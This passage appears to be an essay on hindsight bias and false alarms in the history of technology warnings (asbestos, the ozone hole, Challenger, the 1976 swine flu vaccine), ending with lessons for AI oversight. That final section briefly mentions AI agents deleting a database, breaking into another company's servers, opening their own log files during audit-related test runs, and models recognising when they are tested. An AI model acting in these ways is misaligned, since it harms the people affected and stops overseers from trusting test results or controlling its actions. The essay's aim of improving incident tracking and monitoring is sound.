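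In a hypothetical century, inspectors and doctors issue 10,000 warnings about new technologies, and 100 disasters happen, 90 of them after a warning. An official who receives one of these warnings faces a 0.9 per cent chance that it will come true. That could justify a quick check, such as asking about the health of nine factory workers, but would seldom justify closing an industry. A historian who studies only the disasters will find an ignored warning in nine out of ten cases and may judge the officials too harshly.

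Historians could get a fairer picture by starting from the warnings. Deane warned about four dusty trades in 1898, and one of them, asbestos, is famous because of what happened later. If all four were about as deadly as she feared, officials should have trusted her judgement in general. Ignoring her was still a terrible mistake if the other three were fairly harmless, but it was more understandable.

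Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. A satellite occasionally measured very low ozone over Antarctica as early as 1970, so someone could date the first warning 13 years earlier than the table does. At the time, nobody could tell whether those readings were accurate. According to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, even Shanklin at first thought his finding might be limited to Antarctica and only of scientific interest.

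We now know that temperature was the factor to plot before the Challenger launch. But an analyst who tested 20 irrelevant factors in January 1986 would, on average, have found one that appeared significant at the usual 5 per cent level. This only partly excuses the managers, because the engineers had already singled out temperature for physical reasons before the accident.

Hindsight is hard to guard against in the case of asbestos because it has so few defenders. *Too little too late*, an article on the 1931 rules, notes that historians agree to an unusual degree that regulation came "late" and that manufacturers, scientists and inspectors deserve blame. They may well be right, but the Factory Department's *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* warned that textile factories would need much experimental work before ventilation could remove all the dust. An official who had believed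 Deane in 1898 could have ordered a survey and some improvements, but not equipment that didn't exist.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner looked for false alarms rather than missed warnings. They searched the literature for cases in which somebody claimed that governments had regulated a danger that wasn't real, and found 88. Only four met both conditions for a genuine false alarm: a regulator had acted to reduce the suspected risk, and later evidence had shown, with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more), that the risk didn't exist.

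| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

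One of the 28 real risks was damage to the ozone layer, which critics were still calling a false alarm in 1994. The actual false alarms besides swine flu led to a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

Swine flu was the most harmful of the four. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a US army base fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the 1918 pandemic strain, and one died. The government set out to vaccinate the whole country. One expert adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. About 40 million people had the vaccine before reports linked it to a rare nerve disease. By mid-December there were 107 reported cases and six deaths, and the pandemic never came. Hansen and Tickner still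 think the decision was defensible, given what scientists believed at the time.

They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, and that fear of them is misplaced. The four cases don't support a conclusion that strong, because the 88 came mostly from a few books by critics of regulation and aren't a sample of all precautionary rules. The study shows that these critics often chose bad examples, but not what share of rules were unnecessary. The 14 earlier cases likewise can't show what share of warnings were right.

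The definition also excludes some alarms that did harm. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism lowered vaccination rates in Britain. Someone scanning for risks would count this as a clear false alarm, but the definition excludes it because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

It's also much harder to prove that something is safe than to find evidence of danger. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. Many harmless things will therefore stay among the 32 undecided cases indefinitely. If all 32 were false alarms, along with the 11 on which no regulator acted, the total would rise from four to 47. So the true share of false alarms on the list could be anywhere between about 5 and 53 per cent, assuming that Hansen and Tickner sorted the other cases correctly.

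*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticises an earlier version of Hansen and Tickner's study (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) for labelling highly uncertain risks as "real" where nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, Cox says it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as known causes. Such criteria could classify a non-existent risk as real, which would help explain why the study found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently but stand by their main finding.

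Their case is stronger for nitrites, which stop deadly bacteria growing in meat but can form substances that cause cancer. Critics called this a baseless scare because a ban would have led to more food poisoning. The risk was real, and US regulators dealt with it without a ban by requiring less nitrite together with an additive that blocks the harmful reaction. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008) argue more broadly in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs* that such trade-offs are no reason to reject precaution. That is fair if regulators look for the trade-offs, but a rule that ignores one can do more harm than a false alarm.

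### What carries over to AI

The Therac-25 is the closest parallel to AI agents, because the danger came from software and every hospital ran the same program. A company that buys an AI agent and sees it do something bizarre is in the same position as the hospital in Yakima. It can't tell whether the event was a one-off or a fault that every other customer has too. The developer could tell, but has a reason to call it a one-off. A shared record of unexplained behaviour would help, even if most entries never revealed a fault.

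Like the Challenger chart, incident databases record failures and leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong. In the earlier example, an agent opened its own log file in four of 600 test runs. Suppose the instructions in all four mentioned an audit. If half of the 600 runs mentioned one, that is unremarkable. If only 50 did, the probability that all four would do so by chance is less than 1 in 20,000, and the testers should be worried. They can find out how common such mentions were only by reading the instructions for the uneventful runs. Shuttle engineers had to ask for temperatures from earlier flights and didn't get them, but an AI developer should have its own logs.

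The ozone case suggests that it is useful to count what a filter rejects. NASA's team noticed the ozone hole because the number of flagged readings jumped, even though each reading looked like an error. A monitor that discards implausible reports of AI misbehaviour could easily publish how many it discards each month. A sudden rise would be a reason to investigate, though it might only mean that a hoax was going round.

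Other features of the old cases apply less well to AI. The shuttle had flown only two dozen times, but a developer can run a model thousands of times in an afternoon, so there is less excuse for arguing over seven data points. However, some models can recognise when they are being tested, so their test results may be less reliable than those for an O-ring. Asbestos fibres stayed the same for a century, so evidence from 1930 still applied in 1990, while a finding about one AI model may not hold for its successor.

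Most AI harms on record, such as an agent deleting a database or breaking into another company's servers, appear quickly, whereas diseases caused by asbestos can take 30 years to emerge. Asbestos is therefore a poor guide to how long it will take to recognise that kind of AI harm, and the claim that AI harms must already be accumulating unseen needs separate evidence.

The asbestos case may be a much better guide to slow harms, such as children's growing dependence on chatbots. The latency lacuna can arise whenever a harm takes longer to appear than the product takes to change, even if that is only a few years. ChatGPT's replies about self-harm, for example, seem to have improved a great deal within 2025. A study that followed children for three years would describe chatbots that no longer existed. The companies could then answer, as the asbestos industry did, that the product is far safer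 now, and they might be right. Researchers would have a better chance of finding out if they enrolled both users and non-users now and recorded which model each child used and for how long. Deane wanted a similar comparison for factory workers in 1898.
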